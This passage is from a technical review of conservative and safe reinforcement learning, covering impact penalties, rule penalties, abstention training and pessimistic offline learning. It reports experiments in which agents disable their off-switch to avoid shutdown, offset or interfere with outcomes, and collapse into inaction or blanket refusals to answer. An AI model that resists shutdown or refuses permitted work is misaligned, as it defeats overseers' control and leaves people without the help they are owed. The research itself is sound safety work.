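The restriction slows learning but doesn't stop it, because the agent can always build up enough surplus reward for another trial. It needs only a limited number of trials to recognise that an action is inferior, so the total surplus it needs is also limited. If a better action exists, the agent eventually stops needing the baseline. Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret is unavoidable in the worst case, and that the amount their algorithm adds is close to the minimum. Building up enough surplus at the start to cover all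 future losses would multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example, instead of adding to it.

In simulations, the baseline gave a reward of 0.5, one alternative gave 0.6 and three others gave 0.4. With a 10% allowance, the cautious agent's average regret eventually came close to that of an unrestricted agent.

A very strict floor delays exploration so much that it nearly bans it. An agent that must keep 99.9% of the baseline's reward needs 999 baseline rounds for each round that might yield nothing. If it must keep 100%, baseline rounds never build up any margin for exploring. The agent also learns little while it waits, because data from the baseline policy may reveal only a limited part of how rewards work, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes.

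*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the agent to earn at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's reward in every round, so it cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to make up for a bad one. Like SafeOpt, the agent must infer from what it already knows that a new action will be good enough.

Saving up rewards to offset later losses makes sense for money, because a good week can make up for a bad day. It does not suit injuries, which later rewards cannot undo. It also does not correct a harmful habit that is well rewarded. The agent's savings easily cover trying a harmless alternative with a reward of 0.48 instead of 0.5, but the agent will go back to the habit because its reward is higher.

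## Do penalties for side effects and rule-breaking teach care or inaction?

A robot that loses reward for breaking things can avoid the loss by working carefully or by not working at all. Penalties have produced both results in experiments. Which one an agent learns depends largely on what the designers compare its actions with and how large the penalty is relative to the reward for doing the job.

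An impact penalty changes the reward at each step to

task reward − β × deviation of the present state from the baseline state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* what a good penalty should do. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, because the detour costs little. A robot making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too.

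### What counts as no impact?

The simplest baseline, the starting state, works well if only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it counts as a lasting change from the starting state even though the agent didn't cause it. Under two of the three penalties tested, agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, which researchers call *interference*. Agents with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

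An *inaction* baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing since the start. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent something. In a second test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid losing most of those 15 points by letting the vase break. With several versions of the penalty, the trained agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back, a behavior called *offsetting*.

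*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gets no further penalty for keeping it safe. The agent also isn't penalized when the customer eats the sushi, because that happens whether or not the agent acts. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline avoided both problems.

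The comparison has to look ahead, however. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has not broken it yet, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, then compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can disable its off-switch just before a shutdown. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch, before scaling, is 1 if the comparison looks one step ahead and 250 if it includes the shutdown.

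The stepwise baseline also removes a good reason for an agent to clean up after itself. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel any of that penalty. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the agent should be penalized again for closing the door, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing.

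### How large is a change?

The other design choice is how to measure deviation from the baseline state. One possible measure is whether the agent could still return to that state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

*Relative reachability* instead counts the options that the agent has closed off:

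deviation = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(present, x))

Here R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not repair. If we ignore everything else, there are four possible states, and the agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, for a deviation of 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, for a deviation of 0.75.

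The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs, so Krakovna and colleagues could use the exact calculation only in very small worlds.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q is the total reward the agent could earn from it after a given action. The formulas are:

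- penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(after the action) − Q(after doing nothing)|
- scale = sum over the extra goals of Q(after doing nothing)
- new reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes these values to 10, 2 and 3. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67, which Turner and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17.

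The extra goals need not refer to the harm, because breaking equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designers had in mind. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. An AUP agent with the stepwise baseline, a perfect model of its world and nine steps of lookahead passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. It avoided trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, offsetting and interference. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests.

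The grid worlds also show how sharply care can turn into inaction. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any extra goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled its scale, λ, leaving a total reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was less than the zero an agent got for doing nothing, and the agents never finished.

### What happened in larger worlds

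*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, but damaging them does not change the reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing random yellow cells.

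Their penalty, which was simpler than relative reachability or AUP, deducted a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each entry below gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns, where 0 means no damage. Both figures are averages over 100 levels, each played ten times.

| Task | No penalty | 0.5 per cell | 1.0 per cell | 1.5 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
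| Build, no spawners | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Remove, no spawners | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
| Build, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

The penalty almost always reduced performance. Without spawners, a moderate penalty still made agents a fair amount safer with a small loss in performance. With spawners, the starting-state baseline led agents to interfere on a large scale. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed new growth to keep the board as it had been. At a penalty of 1.5, the disturbance fell to 0.11, about the level of an undisturbed board, but the agents completed only 1% of the task.

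In a navigation task, the agent only had to find the exit. Without a penalty, it succeeded 64.0% of the time. A mild penalty of 0.1 cut that to 6.7%, and a penalty of 0.2 cut it to 3.4%. Average damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75, so the agents did not become safer either. One likely reason they reached the exit less often is that doing so during training took them to a new level, where moving patterns soon brought new penalties. These agents also had no memory and easily walked in circles.

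AUP did better a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). This version used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from images of the game without any information about green patterns. On the building task with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent trained with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task.

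AUP's benefits varied by task. On an easy building task without spawners, it caused about 28% as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned slightly more reward. On an easy removal task, it caused three-quarters as many. On a building task with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. The researchers tested agents on their training levels, so these figures are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar ones. Still, the results show that a penalty need not reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that theirs happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour, which helped it learn faster.

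### Finding a strength between recklessness and paralysis

The best of these agents used a final λ of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be very narrow, so one reduction could take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The problem is worst where small actions have unpredictable effects, because then almost every action looks like a large change.

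Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength automatically while the agent is in use. Several overseers score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a designated cautious one. After every step,

new λ = λ + step size × (harm observed − target harm rate)

so λ rises after harm and falls after safe steps, much like the price on cost in a cost limit. They prove that the long-run harm rate ends up no higher than the target.

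The proof depends on inaction being available as a last resort. For each action, there is a value of λ at which the penalty cancels its advantage:

(usefulness of the action − usefulness of the cautious action) ÷ difference in overseers' scores

If an action scores 8 for usefulness, the cautious one scores 5, and the overseers' scores differ by 10 in total, the usefulness gap divided by that total is 3/10, or 0.3. Once λ reaches the largest such ratio across all situations, the agent always takes the cautious action.

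In practice λ can settle lower. Overman and Bayati had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play a text adventure with five smaller models as overseers. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 steps each time.

| Setting | Ethical violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
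| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward, but stricter targets reduced reward. The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the cautious action was whichever had the fewest violations and the experiment counted only violations beyond that minimum. The guarantee also depends on the cautious action being harmless, so it offers no protection where that action does harm.

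### Penalising specific actions

Designers who know which actions are wrong can penalise them directly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that work on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a company about a bill. Such an agent should not call outside business hours or skip an identity check, but a reward for solving the problem does not penalise either, and breaking these rules may even raise the success rate.

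Their method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a second signal for the steps taken to reach it. A simple program checks every action against a list of rules. It deducts reward from the exact words of an action that breaks a rule, and adds reward to an action that meets a requirement, such as the identity check. The method normalises the two signals separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

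This also helps when every attempt in a GRPO group fails and the outcome reward gives no signal, because some attempts usually break more rules than others.

Models trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every episode of simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. With the full method, violations fell close to zero and success stayed high. Li and Shi then tried TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system and can do damage such as deleting a database. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times with each method.

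| Measure | Outcome reward only | With harm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The penalised agents did more work and less damage, so they had not simply become passive. The small difference in success is well within the variation between runs. But neither version solved many tasks, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the result needs confirming with a more capable model.

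### The inaction trap

A penalty on its own had the opposite effect when Li and Shi trained a larger model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One version received only a penalty for steps that caused errors. Its success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. Adding credit for progress rescued one of three runs. Versions with no penalty kept solving problems in every run.

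Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap* and give four rules for avoiding it:

1. Penalise a specific bad action that a program can check. A penalty for "unproductive" steps invites the agent to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the action that follows the rule.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action early in training, and that it cannot earn the credit by gaming the check.

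The penalties must also fit the job. In a simulated airline service desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to inaction, since an agent that makes no risky calls can't break them. Rules based on the airline's procedures avoided this problem. But agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on outcomes alone, because the hard part was working out what each customer wanted.

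Too many penalties can have the same effect as a lone penalty. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that was penalized separately for repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Together, the penalties outweighed the reward for good writing, and the model began copying its prompt. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60–75%.

The fourth rule matters most for entrenchment. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule. Credit for reading the file therefore had no behavior to reinforce, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success. Adding one worked example to the training data led to perfect success on new versions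 of the task.

This directly shows that training can correct an agent's behaviour only if that behaviour varies. The model lacked the compliant behaviour from the start, so no penalty or limit had suppressed it. But a penalty that makes an agent give up a whole type of action could create the same problem, because later training would have no examples of the action done properly to reward.

### When silence looks like progress

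Language models that guess too often pose a similar problem. A common proposal is to score a right answer +1, a wrong one −λ and "I don't know" 0. A perfectly rational model would then answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 75% if λ is 3. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can instead push a model towards answering "I don't know" to every question.

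Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ = 3, answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2. If the model's willingness to answer depends largely on something all questions share, the penalties on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones.

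A model that has almost stopped answering recovers very slowly, because the reward's effect on its tendency to answer is proportional to the variation in its behaviour, p × (1 − p), where p is its probability of answering. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its old tendency to answer, but this pull contains the same factor, so it also fades as the model stops answering.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards zero, so training appears to be making progress. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the scoring rule caused the model, within ten training steps, to stop answering questions it could still solve.

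GRPO distorts the rule further. When only one attempt in a group of eight gives an answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes its advantage +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. A penalty of 3 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 75% to 50%.

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. The model withholds answers only when people are using it, if its stated confidence falls below a cut-off. In their experiments, this increased both accuracy and the share of questions answered. The approach keeps the limit on behaviour during use, when a wrong answer could mislead someone, without depriving training of evidence.

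### Can an impact penalty protect harms that already exist?

Suppose a factory has a leaking pipe when a robot arrives. The leak is part of the starting state and continues if the robot does nothing, so mending it is a change under all three baselines. Whether that change is penalized depends on the measure. Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, so a repair that closes off nothing gets no penalty. AUP also penalizes gains. If the repair raises the values of the three extra goals from 10, 6 and 4 to 12, 8 and 5, the penalty is 5, the same as for trapping the crate.

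Lindner and colleagues trace this problem to an assumption behind impact penalties, that the world is already arranged to suit people. In their example, an agent finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, but an impact penalty would discourage it from removing the gas.

Penalizing an agent only for losing options would seem to avoid discouraging repairs, but it can fail to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down gains options by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't count those gains. Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both tested this with baselines built on inaction. Relative reachability and AUP agents disabled the switch when their penalties ignored gains, while some versions that counted gains left it alone. Counting gains can therefore help people stop and correct an agent, even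 though it also discourages repairs.

Turner and colleagues see AUP mainly as a way to let people correct the agent. The agent avoids irreversible damage, and the designers notice what the reward left out and change the reward. They could add a reward for mending the leak. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the repair is about 0.17, so a reward of 0.2 would be enough. With λ = 2, the penalty would be 0.5, and the same reward would be too small. If nobody rewards the repair, the robot has little reason to make it even without a penalty.

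The offsetting experiments come closest to showing that a penalty can preserve harm. With the inaction baseline, agents prevented an object from breaking and then broke it themselves; the stepwise baseline stopped this behavior. The broader claim that impact penalties keep existing harms in place is an inference. Lindner and colleagues support it with arguments and examples rather than experiments, and none of the impact-penalty tests described here began with an agent that already had a harmful habit.

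A stepwise penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing, penalizes only some of an agent's bad habits. If a robot scrapes a wall on every trip, doing nothing would avoid the scrape, so the penalty applies to each scrape that changes what the robot could achieve. If the robot's bad habit is failing to close a valve, the habit is the same as doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty.

The risk is greater when designers can't use inaction as the baseline. For a car on a motorway, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline. If that policy follows other cars too closely, an agent may lose reward for dropping back to a safer distance, because doing so deviates from the baseline.

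## Does learning cautiously from past data keep the habits in the data?

An agent can pick up a driver's habit of following too closely even if nobody chooses that driver as a baseline. This can happen in *offline learning*, where the agent has only records of what other people or machines did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains why this approach is useful when patients, customers or students are part of the environment. Engineers may have no accurate simulator, and an agent that experimented on real people could harm them. Learning from records of normal operation requires neither a simulator nor such experiments.

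The drawback is that the agent can't check its estimates. If many actions appear only a few times in the records, some will look excellent by luck, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one of those. Offline methods therefore rely on pessimism.

### A penalty that shrinks with experience

A simple form of pessimism subtracts a penalty that depends on n, the number of times an action appears in the records for a given situation:

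penalty = c ÷ √n

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an exact version, in which c grows with the size of the problem and the required confidence. An action with no records gets the same penalty as an action with one record. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) notes that live agents add a similar term as a bonus to encourage exploration. The paper's method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts the term instead.

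If c is 1, the penalty is 0.03 for a thousand trials and 0.50 for four. These were the penalties in the earlier example of two treatments, where the familiar one scored 0.57 and the rarer one 0.40. If the rarer treatment kept its average benefit of 0.90, it would win after ten trials, with a score of 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58. The agent would need six more trials, which it can't get by training longer on the same records.

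PEVI subtracts the penalty at every step, so a better way of working that takes five unfamiliar actions in a row, each with four records, loses 2.5 in total.

### Copying the old policy where records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the inheritance of habits explicit. Their method, SPIBB, starts from the policy that produced the records and applies three rules in each situation:

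1. Count how often each action appears in the records.
2. If an action appears fewer times than a chosen threshold, copy the old policy's probability of taking it.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the old policy took the worse of two actions 90% of the time, and the records contain 27 trials of that action and three of the better one. If the threshold is ten trials, the better action falls below it and keeps its probability of 10%. The other 90% must go to an action that meets the threshold, and only the worse action does. The new policy is therefore identical to the old one, however good the results of the three trials were.

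More records would help in this case because the old policy sometimes took the better action. About 100 visits to the situation would produce the ten trials needed, and SPIBB could then switch entirely to the better action. The agent would need about 10,000 visits if the old policy took that action once in 1,000 visits, and no number of records would be enough if the old policy never took it.

In return, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy scores at most this much below the old one:

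(constant ÷ √threshold) − estimated improvement over the old policy

Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term, but it also makes the agent copy more. The constant in that term is large. On the 25-square grid used to test SPIBB, a threshold of 10 and 95% confidence make the term well over 100, although no policy there can score more than 1. The case for such small thresholds therefore rests on experiments.

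In that grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records and trained a policy on each. A learner with no caution improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared in the records only once or twice. A looser version of SPIBB stayed above the old policy's score even in its worst 1% of runs.

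Other kinds of caution fared worse. A method that planned for the worst case consistent with the records stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. A method that penalized rarely recorded actions did very well on average at a penalty strength of 0.003, but at 0.004 or more it also ignored the goal, and at 0.002 or less it behaved like the learner with no caution.

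SPIBB's caution hurt its results most when the old policy was bad. In randomly generated problems where the old policy was close to random, SPIBB changed the policy too little when it had few records, though it caught up when it had more. The learner with no caution did better there, both on average and in its worst runs.

The looser version can make a rarely recorded action less likely than it was under the old policy, but not more likely. It has no safety guarantee, although it did better than the strict version in most tests. In the example, if the three trials of the better action happened to go badly, the looser version would cut that action from 10% to zero. Laroche and colleagues note that this could be a disadvantage when each new policy collects the next set of records. The strict version keeps the old habit along with the occasional trials that could later correct it. A follow-up,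 *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), allows small changes to uncertain actions and reports better safety and average performance at a threshold of ten.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the records can also protect an agent from a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. They replaced the true reward in the records with one of three wrong ones: always zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The true reward includes a point for each step the hopper stays up, so the reversed one penalises it for staying up.

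The table shows how many steps the hopper lasted on average, out of a maximum of 1,000, when trained with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC. "Copying" means training a policy only to imitate the records.

| Source of the records | In the records | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Half-trained policy | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
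| Many policies from training | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Half-trained and expert | 622 | 542 | 930 | 965 | 837 | 998 |
| Expert | 973 | 998 | 999 | 997 | 995 | 999 |

Agents with wrong rewards often moved forward well too, and sometimes scored higher on the true reward than agents trained with it.

A grid world shows how this can happen. Touching a key earns 1 point and touching lava loses 1. In the records, runs that touched lava stopped early, while runs that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Li and colleagues trained PEVI on these records with each of three wrong rewards. PEVI initially gives the lowest possible value to anything it has not seen, so it rates a run that stops early as badly as possible. The agent therefore learns to favor runs that continue, and the longest ones lead to the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached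 the key. A policy that copied the records failed because it also copied the bad runs.

Li and colleagues call this preference for staying within the records a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves as if it were forbidden to take actions outside the records. Among the policies that obey this rule in the long run, it picks the one with the highest recorded reward, even if the recorded rewards are wrong.

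How good that policy is depends on the data. Records have a *positive bias* if the policies that stay within them and do best on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. The main theorem is that if the records cover everything the best policy would do and have a strong positive bias, and the learner is sufficiently pessimistic, the learned policy will be close to the best one and rarely leave the recorded situations. If the records contain only safe situations, and some policy can stay within them, the agent will also be safe with high probability.

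Li and colleagues estimate the bias of a real dataset by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. If the best score is 100, a worst result of 80 gives an estimate of 100/20, or 5, and a worst result of zero gives an estimate of 1.

They trained about 16,000 agents in all. The main tests used five algorithms on 15 sets of records from three simulated walking or running robots and on 15 tasks for a robot arm. ATAC and another algorithm with provable pessimism, PSPI, generally did well wherever longer runs were better. Both algorithms usually matched or beat copying on the arm tasks with wrong rewards. Two popular algorithms were less reliable. One, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the value of actions missing from the records. When it learned from expert hopper records with a reward of zero, the hopper lasted only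 19 steps.

The effect largely disappeared for a running robot whose recorded runs all lasted 1,000 steps. Agents trained on those records with wrong rewards usually did no better than agents that simply copied the records. They still reached expert-level performance when the records came from an expert, but staying close to such records amounts to imitating the expert. Varied records also weakened the effect, because the agent could stay close to them in many different ways. Varied data gives an agent more chances to find a better policy, but also makes it depend more on the reward being right.

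Some of the safety in the hopper tests came from how the data was prepared. Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the moment of each fall, which made falling unfamiliar and therefore something to avoid. When ATAC trained on the random policy's records with the true reward, the same deletion raised its average from 79 steps to 567. Li and colleagues also chose the strength of pessimism by checking scores on the true reward, which a designer with only a wrong reward could not do.

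Deleting harmful records may still be a practical safety method. Li and colleagues removed every step with a safety penalty from 16 sets of records from simulated safety tasks, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. Overall, the results were comparable to those of the best specialised safety methods, though agents still incurred high safety penalties on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

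This is the strongest evidence for restricting an agent to what it knows. The restriction made many of the agents behave well even though their rewards were useless or worse.

### When the records favour the wrong behaviour

The same mechanism can preserve a harmful habit. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour. They add that an agent can absorb social prejudices from its data, which are hard to remove by changing the reward labels.

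Suppose every forklift driver in a warehouse cuts a corner where people walk. Cutting the corner earns 10 points for speed. The owner then corrects the reward by deducting 5 points for the danger, so cutting the corner is worth 5 and a longer, safer route is worth 8. But no driver took the longer route, so a pessimistic agent learning from their data gives it the lowest possible value, say 0. The agent therefore cuts the corner, even though its reward is now correct.

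This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the records cover the best policy's actions. Deleting the dangerous trips would not be enough either, because the agent would still have no example of the safe route. The danger follows from how pessimism works, but Li and colleagues did not test a case like this. Their experiments show only pessimism's benefits and the cases where those benefits disappear.

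### What happens when the agent starts to act

Many developers train an agent offline first, then let it keep learning from its own actions. This second stage should supply the missing evidence, but pessimism from the first stage can hinder it.

The agent may abandon a good habit. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL agents often got worse when they began to act, and then spent much of their live experience recovering. Suppose the agent has learned an action worth 0.8, but pessimism has lowered its estimate to 0.1. If it then tries an action worth 0.3, the new action looks better, so the agent switches to it.

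The remedy, a one-line change to CQL, sets a minimum for the value estimates. If the policy that produced the records earned 0.5 on average, training stops pushing the learned policy's estimated value below 0.5. The action worth 0.3 then no longer looks better.

The table shows average scores out of 100 on 11 simulated tasks in which robots had to move through mazes or handle objects.

| Method | Before live learning | After |
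|---|---|---|
| CQL with the floor (Cal-QL) | 44 | 90 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL, another offline method | 50 | 69 |
| CQL, then live learning without pessimism | 42 | 29 |
| Live learning from scratch, with the records | – | 23 |
| Live learning from scratch, without them | – | 4 |

In these tests, removing pessimism at the start of live learning did more harm than good, but correcting the values that pessimism had distorted helped a lot. The floor mattered most when the records were narrow. In one maze, where every record came from a controller that always went from the same start to the same goal, CQL got worse and did not recover. With varied records from a maze of the same size, the floor made little difference.

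In a separate test where a robot had to pick up an object, Nakamoto and colleagues found that three methods that keep an agent close to its data avoided the initial drop but then improved slowly. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) also describes this trade-off, in which constraints steady an agent at the start of live learning but slow it down later.

Whether the agent should stay close to its starting policy depends on how good that policy is. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that preserve the starting policy with methods that go back to the original records. Preserving the policy worked better in 24 of the 32 cases where it was clearly better than the average recorded behaviour, and worse in two. Using the records worked better in 19 of the 23 cases where the starting policy was clearly worse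 than that average, and worse in one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, suggest that developers treat an agent's policy and its value estimates differently. They use the offline stage to train only the policy, by imitation, then add a new network for estimating values and warm it up briefly before live learning. They argue that failed attempts dominate many datasets and lower the value estimates for everything that led to them. On a difficult block-moving task, estimates carried over from conventional offline training stayed low throughout live learning, while a new network's estimates rose quickly. Starting with a new network generally gave equal or better results, and on one puzzle it raised one algorithm's success rate from less than 40% to about 70%.

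Imitation can also narrow an agent's behaviour during live learning. Some agents include a model of the behaviour in the records, and many methods keep updating it as the agent acts. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied this updating when the original records are no longer available. The model then learns to imitate the agent's own recent actions, which become less varied, so the agent gets less of the experience it needs to improve. Freezing the original model led to much better learning with three algorithms across seven groups of simulated tasks. Staying close to past behaviour can therefore help an agent explore, provided that behaviour is varied and not just the agent's own recent habits.

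The right amount of caution also depends on whether the live task matches the records. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same records with different degrees of pessimism. The most pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the records, and the most optimistic did best when the task had changed. The proposed remedy is to keep several policies and let the agent choose among them as it acts. All of these experiments measured only how well the agents did the task, so the habits they found were poor rather than harmful.

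### A cooling system with too little variety in its records

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how narrow records hampered an agent that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane trained to run the cooling systems at two sites. The agent had less than a year of records from a controller that followed fixed rules. Many of the controller's settings never changed, so the agent could not learn from the records what other settings would do. Its model often predicted energy use only from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings. These predictions matched the old records but were useless for choosing better settings.

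Limiting the model to the most relevant measurements helped, but it still couldn't learn how the number of water pumps in use affected energy consumption. The team then trained it only on data from the agent's own exploration, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. They believe the old controller's settings were too closely tied to conditions for the model to separate the effects of the two. They couldn't measure how much excluding the old controller's data helped, because the live experiments were too short to compare versions.

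Even when exploring, the agent discarded any setting that it predicted would break a constraint, with a margin for uncertainty. It scored each remaining setting by its predicted energy use and chose the lowest score. It usually scored pessimistically, adding its uncertainty to the prediction, but when exploring it subtracted the uncertainty. Suppose one setting should use 100 units of energy, give or take 2, and another 101, give or take 10. The agent would usually choose the first, which scores 102 against 111, but when exploring it would choose the second, which scores 91 against 98.

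The agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not from broad, lasting use.

Some of the limits were too strict. The team compared the agent's decisions with the old controller's and found several cases in which the controller had used settings that the agent would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. The agent could not have corrected them by exploring, because it never tried settings that it predicted would break a limit.

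## Does holding a language model close to its starting point keep its flaws?

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself, so that version's flaws may remain after training. The calculation above for two behaviours is a special case of a formula that covers any number of possible answers.

### What the penalty allows

Suppose a model answers one question over and over. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

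average reward − β × KL divergence of π from the reference policy

where β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy, π*, gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

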